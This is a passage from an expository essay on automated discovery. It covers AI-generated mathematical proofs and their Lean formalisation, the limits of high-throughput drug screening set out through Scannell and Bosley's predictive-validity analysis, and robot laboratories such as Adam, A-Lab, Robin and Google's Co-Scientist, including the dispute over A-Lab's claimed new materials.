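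AI systems have also become better at posing conjectures, mostly where a computer can score examples. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, on 67 mathematical problems. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. AlphaEvolve mostly looked for good constructions, but in some cases it went from solutions for a few sizes to a conjectured formula for every size. A second Google system found a proof of one of these formulas, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. Graffiti also proposed patterns that fit examples in the 1980s, but mathematicians had to find the proofs themselves.

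The best candidate for new theory is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, part of the October release. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly outperforming a standard approximation method is intractable. Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She says that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. She found the paper too badly written to read without AI help, and she still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

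So a machine can invent a new mathematical object when a proof needs one. As with the concepts of Lenat's AM, two months is too short a time to tell whether the object is useful for anything else.

### Answers without explanations

Mathematicians disagree about how much of their work this amounts to, partly because they want different things from a proof. Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency and reliability of mathematics. By that standard, a correct formal proof provides most of what one could ask for. Persiflage tells students that the goal is understanding, not being first to prove something by pressing a button, and on that view 17 million lines of Lean are closer to a starting point.

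Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treats this as a matter of degree. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they are. The first, about fluids without friction, has a proof that people can read. The second, about ordinary fluids, has a paper with a clear strategy that still needs to be written up properly. The third, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, existed only in Lean. In October, Tao had also proposed an experiment in using AI to deepen people's understanding of a problem instead of replacing it.

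Aaronson is more struck by the answers themselves. He writes that old questions are now simply getting answered, whereas researchers used to collect clues one at a time, and that it may take years to understand the solutions. His own conjecture left him feeling satisfied, awestruck, tired, and disappointed that people had not got there first. Moshkovitz can imagine a "heavenly" future for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, in which AI could help them check and carry out those ideas.

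Explaining proofs may not remain a human job for long. Claude helped to shorten the Riemann proof within a week, and Moshkovitz got a usable statement of a key step by asking OpenAI's model to combine claims scattered across the paper. But a mathematician still has to read an explanation to judge whether it makes the proof easier to understand, and there are many more proofs than people to read them.

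Younger mathematicians have more at stake. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, three MIT researchers (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before the October release, and so before most of the results described here. The survey measures career expectations, not AI's abilities, but it suggests that many young mathematicians do not count on the remaining human tasks to provide enough jobs.

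### From EQP to Claude

By late 2026 machines could design proofs for some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, whereas older provers could do so for only a few kinds of problem. Machines had also taken over most of the harness. In August 2026 Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days and 13 million lines, while Hales's project to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken about eleven years. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. People still did most of the work of vetting such statements, choosing problems and deciding what could be learned from the proofs.

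Proof checking has changed much less since 1996, but it had to become more robust because AI models got very good at finding bugs, including bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded by encouraging a wide range of independent checkers, 36 at the latest count. Breitner also wrote one with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. He had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in a proof checker without being told to try.

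The larger change is in the generator. EQP guided its search with little more than a preference for short equations. Claude had learned from a vast amount of human mathematics which ideas tend to work, and it could use theories that took people decades to build.

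## High-throughput screening in drug discovery

Drug researchers have no test as reliable as a proof checker, so a compound can pass every laboratory test and still do nothing for a patient. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a biotechnology company, estimates in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that around 90% of drug projects fail in people. Presumably nearly all the failed drugs had first worked in mice and cell cultures.

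High-throughput screening automates the earliest of these tests. Robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds to find a few that might become drugs. Companies adopted it in the 1980s and 1990s and could then test far more compounds, but the cost of discovering a drug still rose.

### How a screen works

A typical campaign, as European Pharmaceutical Review outlines it, goes from a target to a list of confirmed hits. With some details filled in, the steps are:

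1. Biologists choose a *target*, usually a protein that they think a disease depends on. For an infection, it might be an enzyme that the bacterium needs to survive.
2. They devise an *assay*, a test that gives a measurable signal when a compound acts on the target. For example, they might supply the enzyme with a substance that glows when the enzyme breaks it down, so that less light means a blocked enzyme.
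3. Engineers shrink the assay to fit plastic plates with hundreds or thousands of tiny wells.
4. Robots add a different compound from the company's *library* to each well, and a detector measures the light.
5. Software flags each compound whose signal passes a threshold. These compounds are the *hits*.
6. Chemists test the hits again. They also run *counter-screens* to catch compounds that dim the light without touching the enzyme, and they try the rest on other proteins to see how selective they are.
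7. Chemists make variants of the surviving hits. If one is good enough to justify the long work of turning it into a drug, it becomes a *lead*. Tests on animals and then on people come later.

The assay is the check, the compounds are the candidates, and the plates, robots and detector make up the harness.

The follow-up in the sixth step is necessary because real hits are rare. Suppose 50 compounds in a library of 500,000 block the enzyme, and the assay wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The screen will produce about 2,500 false hits along with the 50 real ones. Finding something to follow up is usually easy. Waddell, in *Antibacterial Med Chem*, expects at least a few workable hits from any protein with a pocket that a small molecule can fit into.

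A confirmed hit blocks a protein in a dish. To help a patient, it must also get into the blood, reach the right tissue and enter the right cells, without poisoning the patient or breaking down on the way. Blocking the protein must also make a difference to the disease. The assay measures none of this, so it is only a proxy for whether the compound would help a patient.

Later tests cover more, but most are still proxies for how a drug will do in people. Scannell and Bosley point out in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) that researchers nearly always judge a test by how its candidates do in the next test, not by how they eventually do in people. A screen can therefore look successful because its hits do well in mice, even if neither the screen nor the mouse test is a good predictor of how a drug will do in people.

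### Cheaper tools and more expensive drugs

Scannell and Bosley list several improvements in drug research tools. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of making compounds in bulk let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many in a year. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s.

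In 2012 Scannell and three co-authors compared these gains with the industry's output. They measured output as the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. That number halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a hundredfold fall in total. They called this trend Eroom's Law ("Moore" spelled backwards), after Moore's Law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

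Approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010 while spending grew, according to Scannell in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. Approvals per dollar is a crude measure, because it counts a drug that transforms a disease the same as one that barely improves on its predecessor. But only an enormous correction could explain away a hundredfold decline, and several financial measures have declined as well.

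The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Scannell still considers broadly right:

- New drugs have to compete with a growing stock of good old ones, most of them now cheap. Scannell calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem. Unbranded generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%.
- Regulators have become more cautious since the thalidomide disaster led to stricter US rules in 1962. Scannell now thinks that this label blames regulators too much, since they reflect what the public expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as "experimental material".
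- Companies that had earned very good returns got into the habit of answering problems with more money and more staff.
- Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chances of working in people.

Only the last of these is directly about screening, and nobody has convincingly worked out how much each contributed. Scannell argues that a good explanation has to account for a decline that was both very large and gradual. Competition from old drugs could also explain such a decline, so the decline alone is weak evidence against screening.

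The fall in drugs per dollar stopped in 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell's essay describes a modest rise in drugs per dollar, though in the later interview with Lubroth he says that the figure has "bumped around flat". Part of the improvement comes from drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, so fewer patients can take the average new drug.

### GSK's seventy antibacterial screens

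In 1995 scientists sequenced the complete genome of a bacterium for the first time, which let drug companies search all of a bacterium's genes for targets. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) picked genes that a range of harmful bacteria need to survive and that have no close human counterpart, so that a drug against them might not harm the patient. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) reports that the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 screening campaigns over seven years.

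Each campaign tested up to 500,000 compounds. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) reports that together they produced 16 hits and five leads, but no compound that worked against many kinds of bacteria and was worth testing in people. Patrick Vallance, then GSK's head of research, put the success rate at 7% in 2014 slides, compared with an industry average of 80% across all kinds of disease. Pfizer got four leads from 62 screens. In all, 34 companies ran more than 125 antibacterial screens, none of which led to a credible drug candidate.

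The shortage was of suitable leads, not targets. David Pompliano, who co-wrote the GSK paper, gave a talk that year subtitled "It's not about the target". In the abstract (Pompliano, 2007, *Antibacterial discovery*), he describes success in finding suitable leads for any new target as "extremely limited".

In the review *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013), the microbiologist Kim Lewis found it peculiar that modern libraries, with about ten million compounds between them, had produced nothing, when a much smaller search had succeeded seventy years earlier. Gerhard Domagk discovered Prontosil, the first sulfa drug, in the 1930s after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes.

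Domagk tested the dyes on mice infected with streptococci. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice, and chemists then refined it into Prontosil. The dye had no effect on bacteria in a culture because the body has to convert it into its active form, so a screen on cultured bacteria or an isolated protein would have missed it.

Scannell and colleagues think the compounds that did well in GSK's screens mostly failed to build up inside bacteria, which have barriers that keep foreign molecules out and pumps that expel the ones that get in. Some of the target genes may also have been essential to the bacteria in the laboratory but not in an infected animal. A compound that cures an infected mouse has both built up inside the bacteria and hit a target they need in a living animal.

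Other explanations are possible. The companies' libraries had too few of the kinds of molecule that make good antibiotics, and a broad-spectrum drug is harder to find than one that treats streptococci. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk also had a limited range of compounds to choose from, and that the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests he would have recognised.

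The comparison is still biased in Domagk's favor, because he is famous for having succeeded and he was searching before anyone had found the easier antibiotics. Most of the later discoveries came from screening soil microbes, but Lewis explains that even this method became impractical because new classes of antibiotic got harder to pick out among the known ones. GSK's experience is good evidence that its assays were poor proxies, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference in results was due to Domagk's use of mice.

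### Scannell and Bosley's model

Scannell and Bosley compared the benefits of a better test with those of a faster one. In their model, each compound has a score on the test and a true value in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity.

Researchers take a compound forward if its score *S* reaches a threshold *s*. The compound succeeds if its true value *V* reaches a second threshold *v*, which is higher when regulators are stricter or existing drugs are better. The model's main measure of performance is the share of the compounds taken forward that succeed:

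```
share = P(S ≥ s and V ≥ v) / P(S ≥ s)
```

Faster screening allows a higher score threshold. A laboratory that tests 100 compounds for each one it takes forward can accept only the top 1%, which means a score at least 2.3 standard deviations above average. If it tests 1,000, it can accept only the top 0.1%, or at least 3.1 standard deviations above average.

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of successes more than testing ten times as many compounds did. They suspect that most people in drug research would consider a tenfold increase in speed large, and a 0.1 difference in correlation small and lost in experimental noise. Where the correlation was very low, even a thousandfold increase in speed achieved little.

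The 2022 paper gives an example in which one compound in 1,000 is good enough to work in patients. If a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds using a test with a predictive validity of 0.4 and picks the one that scores best, it has a 5% chance of picking a good one. With a validity of 0.5, the chance is 10%. To get the same improvement without a better test, the laboratory would have to screen about 40 times as many compounds.

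One good test is better than several mediocre ones in a row. Suppose each test passes the top tenth of compounds, and a tenth of all compounds are good enough to succeed. With a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome in patients, researchers have to screen 14 compounds for every success they find. With three tests that each have a correlation of 0.6, they have to screen 70, and a larger share of the compounds that pass will fail later. Adding a second test can lower the share of passing compounds that succeed if it largely duplicates the first and has little to do with the outcome in patients.

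### A simplified illustration

A simpler calculation than Scannell and Bosley's illustrates why this happens. Suppose that scores and true values both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is *r*. A compound with score *S* then has a true value of *r* × *S* on average. If a laboratory tests *N* compounds and keeps only the top scorer, that compound's expected true value is *r* times the expected highest score among *N* compounds.

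| Compounds tested | Expected top score | Winner's true value, r = 0.5 | Winner's true value, r = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |
| 100 million | 5.71 | 2.86 | 3.43 |

A laboratory that screens 1,000 compounds using a test with a correlation of 0.5 can raise the winner's expected value from 1.62 to 1.94 by improving the correlation to 0.6, or to 1.93 by keeping the old test and screening ten times as many compounds. For a laboratory that already screens a million compounds, the better test gives 2.92, while screening a hundred times as many compounds gives only about 2.86.

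Screening more compounds helps so little because the top score rises slowly. Going from 1,000 compounds to 10,000 raises it by 0.61, and with a correlation of 0.5, only half of that is a real gain. The better test adds a tenth of the whole top score, so it adds more when the top score is already high.

The same formula supports the comparison with Domagk if one accepts the correlations that Scannell and colleagues assumed, 0.8 for the mice and 0.2 for the modern screens. The best of 200 compounds tested in mice then has an expected value of about 2.2, and the best of ten million in a modern screen has about 1.1. Nobody measured either correlation, so the calculation shows only that the smaller screen could have done better.

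The illustration also leaves out cost, which is easier to find out for more robots than for an extra 0.1 of correlation. Real data also may not follow a bell curve at the extremes. The top scorer among a million compounds may well be one that interferes with the assay, in which case the correlation is weakest among the compounds that researchers select. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results.

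### Why predictive validity is hard to manage

To measure a test's predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give patients a broad sample of compounds, including ones that had failed the test. They can't do that, so only compounds that passed reach patients, and the results take years. Even with a broad sample, researchers would need hundreds of compounds to be confident that a correlation was 0.7 and not 0.5. In practice, estimates of predictive validity are therefore educated guesses.

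Speed, by contrast, is easy to measure and report to managers. The incentives also favour new compounds over better tests, because a company can patent a compound. If it develops a better disease model and uses it to find a good target, competitors can learn the target from the first published trial results and make their own drugs against it. Scannell also told Lubroth that scientists rarely call their own models rubbish, because they worry that managers will cancel their programmes.

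Researchers could often learn something about a test's validity just by comparing its conditions with how patients are treated, without calculating a correlation coefficient. By 2007, according to a review that Scannell and colleagues quote, at least 883 treatments for stroke had shown some benefit in animals. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only two clearly worked. One of the failures was the drug tirilazad. The typical delay between the stroke and the treatment was ten minutes in the animal studies and five hours in the human trials.

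Such comparisons seem to be uncommon. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers on compounds about to enter human trials for the first time. Fewer than a third gave any justification for the choice of animal model, and none discussed the alternatives.

### How good tests become scarce

Scannell and Bosley suggest that the predictive validity of tests has declined on average, and that this partly explains Eroom's Law. A good test leads to good drugs, which eventually become cheap generics and leave little reason to look for more, so researchers move on to other diseases. Tests of stomach acid secretion, for example, led to ulcer drugs so safe and effective that the tests now have little commercial use. A poor test doesn't produce a cure, so researchers may keep using it for decades, as they have with fast-growing cancer cells in dishes.

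The hypothesis accounts for a large, gradual decline. It also fits the recovery since 2010, because researchers can build relatively good models of rare diseases with a single genetic cause. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because nobody knows what the correlations were in 1960 or what they are now.

The history of hepatitis C is better evidence that the lack of a good test can delay a field. Scientists identified the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no practical way to test drugs against it. Ten years later, researchers created *replicons*, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells but lack the instructions for the virus's outer parts. Some replicons include a firefly gene that makes the cells glow more brightly when more copying occurs.

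Robots could then screen for compounds that stopped the copying. Replicons were critical to discovering most of the first drugs that attack the virus directly, and these drugs cure the infection quickly. A replicon is a less realistic model of the virus than an infected cell, but it reproduces the part of the virus's life cycle that the drugs had to stop.

### The defence of screening

Hepatitis C shows that screening can work very well with a good assay. Macarron, Banks and colleagues, who are screening practitioners, defend the method more broadly in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research* (2011). They reject as myths the claims that screening contributed to the industry's decline and stifled creativity. They regard it as one proven tool among several, and as essential for finding new kinds of chemical structure.

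They are right that screening can't have caused most of the decline, which began around 1950, decades before screening robots came into use. The more reasonable complaint is that screening failed to reverse it. One co-author, David Burns, had earlier told the trade journalist Patrick McGee that screening was "not the panacea". Others in McGee's article argued that drugs take so long to develop that the investments of the previous fifteen years were only just maturing.

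Counts of approved drugs give some support to both sides. *How were new medicines discovered?* (Swinney and Anthony, 2011) traced the origins of the 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. It distinguishes *target-based* discovery, which starts from a chosen protein, from *phenotypic* screening, which looks for a useful effect in cells or animals, as Domagk did. Of the drugs, 75 were first-in-class, meaning that they worked in a new way. These included 50 small molecules and 25 biological products such as antibodies.

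| Small-molecule drugs, 1999 to 2008 | Phenotypic screening | Target-based discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-in-class | 28 | 17 |
| Followers of existing drugs | 30 | 83 |

Target-based discovery did much better with follower drugs than with first-in-class drugs, and predictive validity is a likely reason. Researchers working on a new target have to guess whether it matters to the disease. Once a first drug has worked in patients, they know the target matters, so an assay on it is a much better proxy for whether a compound will help patients.

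Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann (2014), in *The discovery of first-in-class drugs*, later extended the period to 2013 and found, by contrast, that 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs came from target-based discovery. They argue that the approach was too new for the earlier figures to show its full effect. Their total includes biological products as well as small molecules, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

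Neither count shows whether mass screening was worth the money. The categories don't separate screening from other methods, because a target-based project can start from a known molecule and robots can run phenotypic screens too. The counts also leave out failures, and seventeen successes would be a far better result from 50 projects than from 5,000.

### Which parts of the work machines took over

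Robots took over running assays, and methods for making many compounds at once supplied enormous numbers of candidates. Medicinal chemists still do most of the work of turning a hit into a drug, though models that design molecules have begun to do some of it. The decisive test is still a trial in patients, where researchers must wait for people to fall ill or recover, and faster robots don't shorten that wait.

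People also chose the targets, invented the assays and decided whether a result in a dish was worth pursuing. These decisions determine predictive validity, and automation made mistakes in them more wasteful, because a company could now run a poor assay half a million times. Scannell sees the same risk in training AI systems on poor biological models, which he says just "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

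He would still rather have both quality and quantity. Antibiotic researchers have been moving toward both since the first target-based screens failed, by going back to testing compounds on live bacteria, as their predecessors did in the 1940s. Robots can now do much of that testing at very high speed.

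## Robot laboratories that choose their own experiments

Screening robots work through a library of compounds in the order people set, and chemists interpret the hits. A few research groups have tried to build automated laboratories that form a hypothesis, choose an experiment to test it, run the experiment and draw a conclusion.

### Adam and the yeast genes

The first well-known robot laboratory to choose its own experiments was Adam, which a team at Aberystwyth University in Wales put into service at the end of 2005. Adam's job was to find the genes for "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and yeast cells make each one from the instructions in one or more genes. An enzyme was called an orphan if biologists were confident that it existed but did not know which gene it came from.

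Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, describe how it worked:

1. Adam searched a computer model of yeast's chemistry for reactions with no known gene.
2. It looked up genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searched yeast's own genes for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that this gene makes that enzyme.
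4. It used the model to predict which nutrients would affect the growth of yeast that lacked the gene. If the missing enzyme makes something the cell needs, for instance, adding that substance to the food should help.
5. Robots grew the altered yeast and ordinary yeast, each with and without the nutrient, and measured how cloudy the cultures became as the cells multiplied.
6. Software compared the growth curves and accepted or rejected the hypothesis.

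Adam could start more than 1,000 of these experiments a day. *The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) reports that Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and that 18 of them passed its statistical test. The team then searched the literature by hand and found that five of the 18 were already known. Adam had treated those five as open questions only because its database was incomplete. Another was probably wrong, which left 12 new findings.

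The team also checked some of Adam's conclusions more directly. Adam had linked three genes to a single enzyme that yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. People purified the three proteins and showed in a test tube that each could do the enzyme's job, which may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle. One of the three was among the genes already known, so the team directly tested only two of the 12 new findings. The evidence for the other ten was indirect and came from growth curves.

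Adam predicted that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase. The experiment ran properly and yeast without the gene grew differently, as predicted, but the hypothesis was probably still wrong. The gene also helps to regulate the cell's metabolism, which could explain the difference in growth by itself. Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation, so Adam could not generate this alternative hypothesis.

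King and colleagues call Adam's discoveries modest but not trivial, which seems fair. Adam chose the hypotheses and experiments, but people had picked the question and built the model it worked with.

### A-Lab's 41 new materials

A much bigger claim came in November 2023 from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A-Lab makes inorganic powders, the class of material that includes ceramics and most battery electrodes. Databases list very large numbers of compounds that calculations predict to be stable but that nobody has made, and A-Lab was meant to try making some of them.

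Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, explain the loop:

1. Researchers gave A-Lab a list of target compounds, which they had filtered from a database of predictions.
2. A model trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients for each target, by analogy with similar materials. A second model suggested a temperature.
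3. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine.
4. Software worked out from the X-ray pattern which compounds the product contained and in what proportions.
5. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm looked at which reactions had got in the way and chose ingredients that would avoid them.

The last step sometimes helped a lot. One attempt at making a calcium iron phosphate produced two intermediate compounds that had little tendency to react further. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate, which raised the yield by about 70%. The algorithm improved the results for nine targets, six of which had not formed at all with the first recipes.

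A-Lab ran for 17 days and tried about 350 recipes. The team reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets.

### What the X-ray patterns showed

Within months, Leeman, Liu and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The main problem was disorder. The atoms in a crystal occupy a repeating pattern of positions, and in many compounds two elements share one set of positions at random. The predictions that A-Lab worked from always gave each element its own positions, because disordered crystals are hard to simulate. Many of its targets were therefore ordered versions of known disordered compounds.

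One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen. In the predicted compound, the tin and antimony atoms sit in separate places, while in the known compound they are mixed. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 electrons while antimony has 51, so the two versions give almost identical patterns. A-Lab's measurement fitted both. Leeman and colleagues point out that the known compound belongs to the family of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

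For other targets, the X-ray data were enough to distinguish the versions, and they were evidence against the new one. For example, an ordered magnesium nickel oxide should have produced extra peaks, but these were missing.

The A-Lab paper classed 36 of its products as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one serious problem with the analysis of 35 of them, and several had more than one:

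| Problem | Products affected |
| --- | --- |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Very poor fit between the model and the measured pattern | 18 |
| Fitted structure different from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

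In January 2026, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explained that "new" had meant new to A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The researchers had reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, with the other four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound because it had been in the training data. The corrected total is 36 out of 57, counting partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

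The correction withdraws the claim of discovery but keeps the claim of synthesis. The synthesis claim has decent support, since outside reviewers checked the new analysis, but Leeman and colleagues had thought that several samples were just mixtures of known compounds. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) still describes the success rate as disputed.

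### A failure of interpretation

The robots handled hundreds of powders with few breakdowns, which even the critics found impressive. Leeman and colleagues recovered the measurements from the published graphs, without repeating any syntheses, and came to a different conclusion.

A-Lab's software tested whether the target compound could account for the X-ray pattern. Showing that a material is new also requires ruling out every known compound that might plausibly have formed instead. Adam had made the same kind of mistake with its glutaminase gene, when it confirmed a prediction without considering a rival explanation. Faster robots would only have given A-Lab more X-ray patterns to misread. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of such laboratories, similarly argues that a system can increase its throughput without improving the evidence for its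 claims.

People share the blame with the software. They chose to count a compound as new if it was missing from certain databases. When the automatic fit was poor, they sometimes substituted a disordered structure and still recorded a success.

Novelty is also hard for people to establish. Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted compounds themselves by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They had screened out known compounds beforehand, but a more thorough literature search later showed that three of the products were already known. Only three of the 34 targets gave a new compound with a structure that the databases predicted to be stable, and ten gave disordered versions. Three in 34 is far below A-Lab's 63%, mostly because the Florida group defined success much more strictly, though it also worked with metallic compounds and used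 a different method.

Success also depends heavily on the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues mention an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all from one family chemists understand well, and another that tried 15 candidates in less familiar chemistry and made none.

### Robin

Adam and A-Lab could only propose the kinds of experiments their designers had planned for, whereas a language model can read the literature on almost any disease and suggest something to try.

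Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, uses language-model agents to search the literature and analyse data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a major cause of blindness, dry age-related macular degeneration. Robin went through 151 papers, listed ten possible mechanisms and used a language model to rank them. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs and digests debris, and Robin chose to look for a drug that would make the cells do this better. After going through about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs.

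People did all the laboratory work. They tested the top five suggestions on cells in dishes, using fluorescent beads instead of the material Robin had proposed for the cells to swallow, because beads were available. One drug worked, from a class called ROCK inhibitors. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and proposed another batch of drugs to test. People tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

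Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin identified and "validated" a treatment candidate. The experiments showed that the cells took up more beads, which doesn't establish that the drug would save anyone's sight. The size of the effect is also unclear. Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase, whereas a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysts have to decide which readings come from healthy single cells and which to discard, and those decisions can change the result. Both analyses found an increase, but anyone deciding whether to pay for a trial would want to know which number is right. Robin's data analysis also relied heavily on instructions written by experts.

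The idea was a sensible combination of existing ones. Robin's search had found one paper in which the first ROCK inhibitor improved the same function in cells from human donors. Robin made the connection and proposed it for this disease, which is useful work that people often take years to get round to.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist also consists of language-model agents. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a tournament of simulated debates ranks the hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests of the system's ideas. Scientists set the goals, chose which suggestions to pursue and ran the experiments.

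The first goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's top 30, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in dishes. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many of the specialists' own choices would have done the same. One of the three, binimetinib, was very potent in most of the cell lines, but an earlier trial in patients with relapsed leukaemia had found only limited benefit.

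The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. They tested three, and one, KIRA6, worked. It inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the dose that affected the non-cancerous comparison cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed a higher dose than the comparison cells did, so in some patients the drug could harm healthy cells at doses too low to inhibit the cancer.

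In the second test, Co-Scientist looked for new ways to treat liver scarring. Experts chose three of its proposed targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells.

In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread between species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had already found that the DNA uses tails from a variety of viruses, but had not yet published the answer. After two days, Co-Scientist put the same explanation at the top of its list. This is impressive, though the researchers had given it a question they already knew was worth asking and possible to answer.

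Co-Scientist's rankings are a proxy for the quality of an idea. A model produces them by judging debates about competing hypotheses, and Gottweis and colleagues note that the rankings are not based on independent ground truth. In a small comparison, experts' preferences roughly agreed with the rankings, but nobody has tested enough of the ideas in a laboratory to know how well a high rank predicts success.

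### Closing the loop in 2026

Robin and Co-Scientist had no robots, and A-Lab had no language model that could reason about its results. Laboratories have since started to combine robots with such models. The Berkeley group built a second A-Lab for air-sensitive materials, and *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes how a language-model agent designs that lab's experiments on lithium compounds.

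In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported one of the year's more convincing results, on a problem with a simple score. They said GPT-5 had cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The model chose the mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. People still prepared the materials and looked after the equipment, and the result covers only one protein.

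The robots measured how much protein each mixture produced, and the ingredients had known prices, so the score was the goal itself or close to it. That left little for the system to misinterpret or for people to dispute. Older automated laboratories have also done well on problems like this. The review *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* mentions one from 2021 that tuned an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings.

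A-Lab's X-rays could show what a powder was made of, but even a correct identification would not show whether a new material was useful. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) argues that autonomous laboratories need better ways to measure what a material does as well as its structure.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

It is much harder for a drug to succeed in patients than in cells. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 paper by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, covers results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase I trials, which mainly test safety, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II trials, the first serious test of whether a drug benefits patients, four out of ten had succeeded, which is about average.

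Ten drugs are too few to settle much, since four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if AI had become good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but no better than people at guessing which proteins matter in a disease.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025) reports encouraging results from a 12-week trial with 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

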